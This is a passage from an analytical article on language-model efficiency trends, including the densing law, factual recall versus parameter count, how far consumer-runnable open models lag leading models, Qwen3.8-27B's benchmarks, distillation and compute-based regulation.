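On SimpleQA Verified, a 20-point gap would correspond to an 18-fold difference in size. The actual difference is 6.7-fold, so by this test Alibaba's newer models hold less knowledge per parameter than its older ones. Contamination may have inflated Thinking-2507's score, and the other two recall tests suggest that the size needed for the same ability halves every three to four months. Even so, a user who needs a model to answer such questions from memory can't replace the 235B model with the 35B one.

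### Recall across many models

This pair's results on recall are unusually good. Li tested the densing law on 100 open models and found that recall at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). If the densing law applied to facts, recall should have risen by 1.29 points a month. On Li's trend, halving a model's size lowers recall by about 4.8 points, so at 0.13 points a month, the size needed for the same recall would halve about every three years. Even at the top of the interval, halving would take about 15 months.

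Li concludes that the densing law holds for reasoning and instruction following, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, but not for factual knowledge. A model can't work out the year a contest began from general principles, so it has to store that fact. On this view, small models catch up on popular benchmarks because those benchmarks mostly measure reasoning and instruction following.

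Facts take up space, but that doesn't fully explain the flat trend. The 35B model is probably far below its storage limit, so its developer could still add facts without adding parameters. Alibaba seems to have done this between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, when recall rose by ten points at almost the same size. The flat average may partly reflect what developers chose to work on.

### Why a chosen pair overstates the trend

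A company with dozens of models and tests can nearly always find a small new model that beats a large old one on some test. In April 2026, Alibaba said that Qwen3.6-27B surpassed Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which was 65 days old and had 15 times as many total parameters, on all major coding benchmarks (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). If that were a trend, the total parameters needed for the same ability would halve every 17 days. The new model takes less memory, but it uses 27 billion parameters per token, while the old one uses 17 billion.

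The original 235B model scored 71 per cent on GPQA Diamond in April 2025. In July, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 also scored 71 per cent, according to Epoch AI, with about an eighth of the parameters. That is equivalent to halving the parameter count every month for the same score, though on only one test.

The apparent rate also depends on the starting model. The densing law follows the most efficient model at each date, but Thinking-2507 was not especially efficient for its size. Ten days before its release, LG AI Research released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 82 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured Thinking-2507 at 84 and 79 per cent. When Thinking-2507 came out, a model smaller than the 35B model was therefore already within five points of it on both tests. Starting from Thinking-2507 makes it look as though Alibaba made the whole sevenfold cut in the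 following seven months.

### From leading models to a home graphics card

Epoch measured how long open models that run on one consumer graphics card take to match the scores of leading models. This measure doesn't depend on which two models a developer chooses to compare. Epoch first calculated the largest model that fits on a card, allowing for 4-bit weights, 8,000 tokens of text and some overhead. The limit was 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500. Epoch then fitted one line to the record scores of leading models over time and another to those of small open models, and calculated the average time between the lines.

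| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Arena, based on human votes | 12.4 months |

These figures date from August 2025 and are the latest for consumer cards in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its research up to late October 2026. Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The lag is longer on human votes, which are harder to prepare for, and this is consistent with Epoch's warning. However, small models were gaining 125 rating points a year in those votes, compared with 80 for leading models.

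Epoch's size limit is too strict for the 35B model's design. Epoch set aside about 7 GB for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token text, while the 35B model needs less than 0.2 GB. With a cache that small, the RTX 5090 could hold a model with about 55 billion parameters.

Epoch's index gives a rough update. The table matches three small open models with a leading model that scored about the same.

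| Small open model | Total parameters | Released | Index | Leading model at about that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | 11 months |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | February 2026 | 144.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (144.6) | 11 months |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 15 months |

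Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point error in a small model's score would change its lag by two to three months. Two of the lags are within Epoch's earlier range and the third is above it. Because the index is a different measure, the higher lag doesn't show that small models have fallen further behind.

Open models of any size are closer to the frontier than those home users can run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that their lag had averaged four months since January, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Most of the one-year delay for home users therefore seems to come from waiting for a model that is small enough.

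### Qwen3.8-27B

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's five-week-old GPT-5.6 Luna. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called this "truly astonishing" because the model was only one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. A commenter in the forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* said that Qwen3.8-27B's predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 38.

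The near tie with much larger models may not hold on other tests. After Artificial Analysis revised its index, Qwen3.8-27B reportedly scored 20, while Alibaba's larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 28.5. GPT-5.6 Luna was the weakest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models on Epoch's index.

Qwen's own results for Qwen3.8-27B are uneven, like the 35B model's. Compared with Qwen3.6-27B, its score rose from 13.3 to 42.2 on DeepSWE, a test of software work, but only from 87.8 to 89.2 on GPQA Diamond. It also beats Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, by 61.7 to 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, but Opus leads by 5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 9 on HLE. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks before running its own models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

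Qwen3.8-27B has about a ninth as many total parameters as the 235B model. But it is dense, so it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, more than the 235B model's 22 billion. It also writes very long reasoning. A commenter in the same thread estimated that it used 2.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Luna, and Willison (2026) also complained about its long reasoning in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. The programming blog Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen3.8-27B, running on a home computer, took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet to do some work.

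The densing law doesn't account for either of these. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing parameters with the total computation needed for an answer. By that measure, the 35B model would still be a clear advance on Thinking-2507, since it needed less than a quarter of the computation on Artificial Analysis's tests. Qwen3.8-27B might not be a clear advance by the same measure.

### Better methods or more training

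Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. According to Epoch, training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times as much as the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws recommended. Those laws minimise the cost of training, but a developer who expects heavy use may sensibly spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

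Some of the apparent gain in efficiency is therefore a shift of compute from running models to training them. This shift should also get harder to repeat, because more data reduces only the term *b*/*D*^*β* in the scaling law above. The term *a*/*N*^*α*, which depends on model size, stays the same unless the developer finds a better method.

Prices have fallen more slowly than the densing law would suggest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. The study attributes the fall to economic forces and better hardware as well as more efficient algorithms, so algorithms probably account for only part of it. The densing law implies that better models alone cut the size needed for the same ability 14-fold a year. The two studies used different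 models and tests, but the gap suggests that cost hasn't fallen as fast as size, perhaps because newer models write more tokens.

Xiao and colleagues found that prices fell faster, from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in December 2022 to $0.075 for a model at least as good in August 2024. Their comparison is between a new product that had almost no competition and the cheapest one in a crowded market, and it doesn't account for the number of tokens per answer.

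### Whether small models depend on large ones

Small models may also improve because developers train them on the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation. Epoch names it as one reason that models running on home hardware catch up so quickly, along with better graphics cards and the growth of open models. If distillation is a major cause, small models will tend to lag behind large ones, and their progress would slow if developers stopped training larger models.

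NVIDIA's recent open models fit this account. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained each model for 1 trillion tokens to imitate the next larger one in its range. Lightning, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, learned from a 120-billion-parameter model. Super, with 120 billion total and 12 billion active, learned from the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Super scored 51.8 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, beating the finished Ultra, which has 4.6 times as many active parameters.

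To beat its teacher model, Super must also have learned from another source. NVIDIA trained it on software projects, including their change histories and records of agents at work. In a controlled comparison, this stage raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.4 to 61.8 per cent. Learning from a larger model may have given Super a better start, but this gain came from data about the task.

A stronger objection comes from Xiao and colleagues, who compared several small models with the larger ones their developers had made them from, by distillation or by pruning (removing parts of a network). Only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained the small models for long enough. The result doesn't show that distillation is useless, because the relevant comparison is with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.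 Alibaba's experiment on Qwen3-8B came close to that comparison, and distillation beat reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time.

### Access, local use and regulation

Epoch concludes that the most advanced AI abilities become widely available for local development and experimentation in under a year. Xiao and colleagues expect capable models to run on phones and home computers with little power. They also conclude that developers should aim for density instead of the highest possible score, because a smaller model will soon match any large one, leaving little time to recover the large model's cost.

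Tests of Qwen3.8-27B support the claim about home computers, at least for coding. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, found that a 4-bit, 17 GB version matched the full 55 GB model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 4-bit version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, with room for about 64,000 tokens. However, a 1-bit version did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond.

Dangerous abilities spread the same way. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

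These trends also bear on rules that treat the amount of training computation as a sign of capability. Epoch's May 2026 data lists estimates of training computation next to index scores:

| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |

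Thinking-2507 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a quarter of GPT-4's computation. It scored about the same as Grok 4 with a hundredth of Grok 4's computation, though Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative.

The number of parameters is no better as a sign of general ability. But it does predict how much a model knows, so Li proposes using tests of obscure facts to roughly estimate the size of closed models whose developers don't disclose it.
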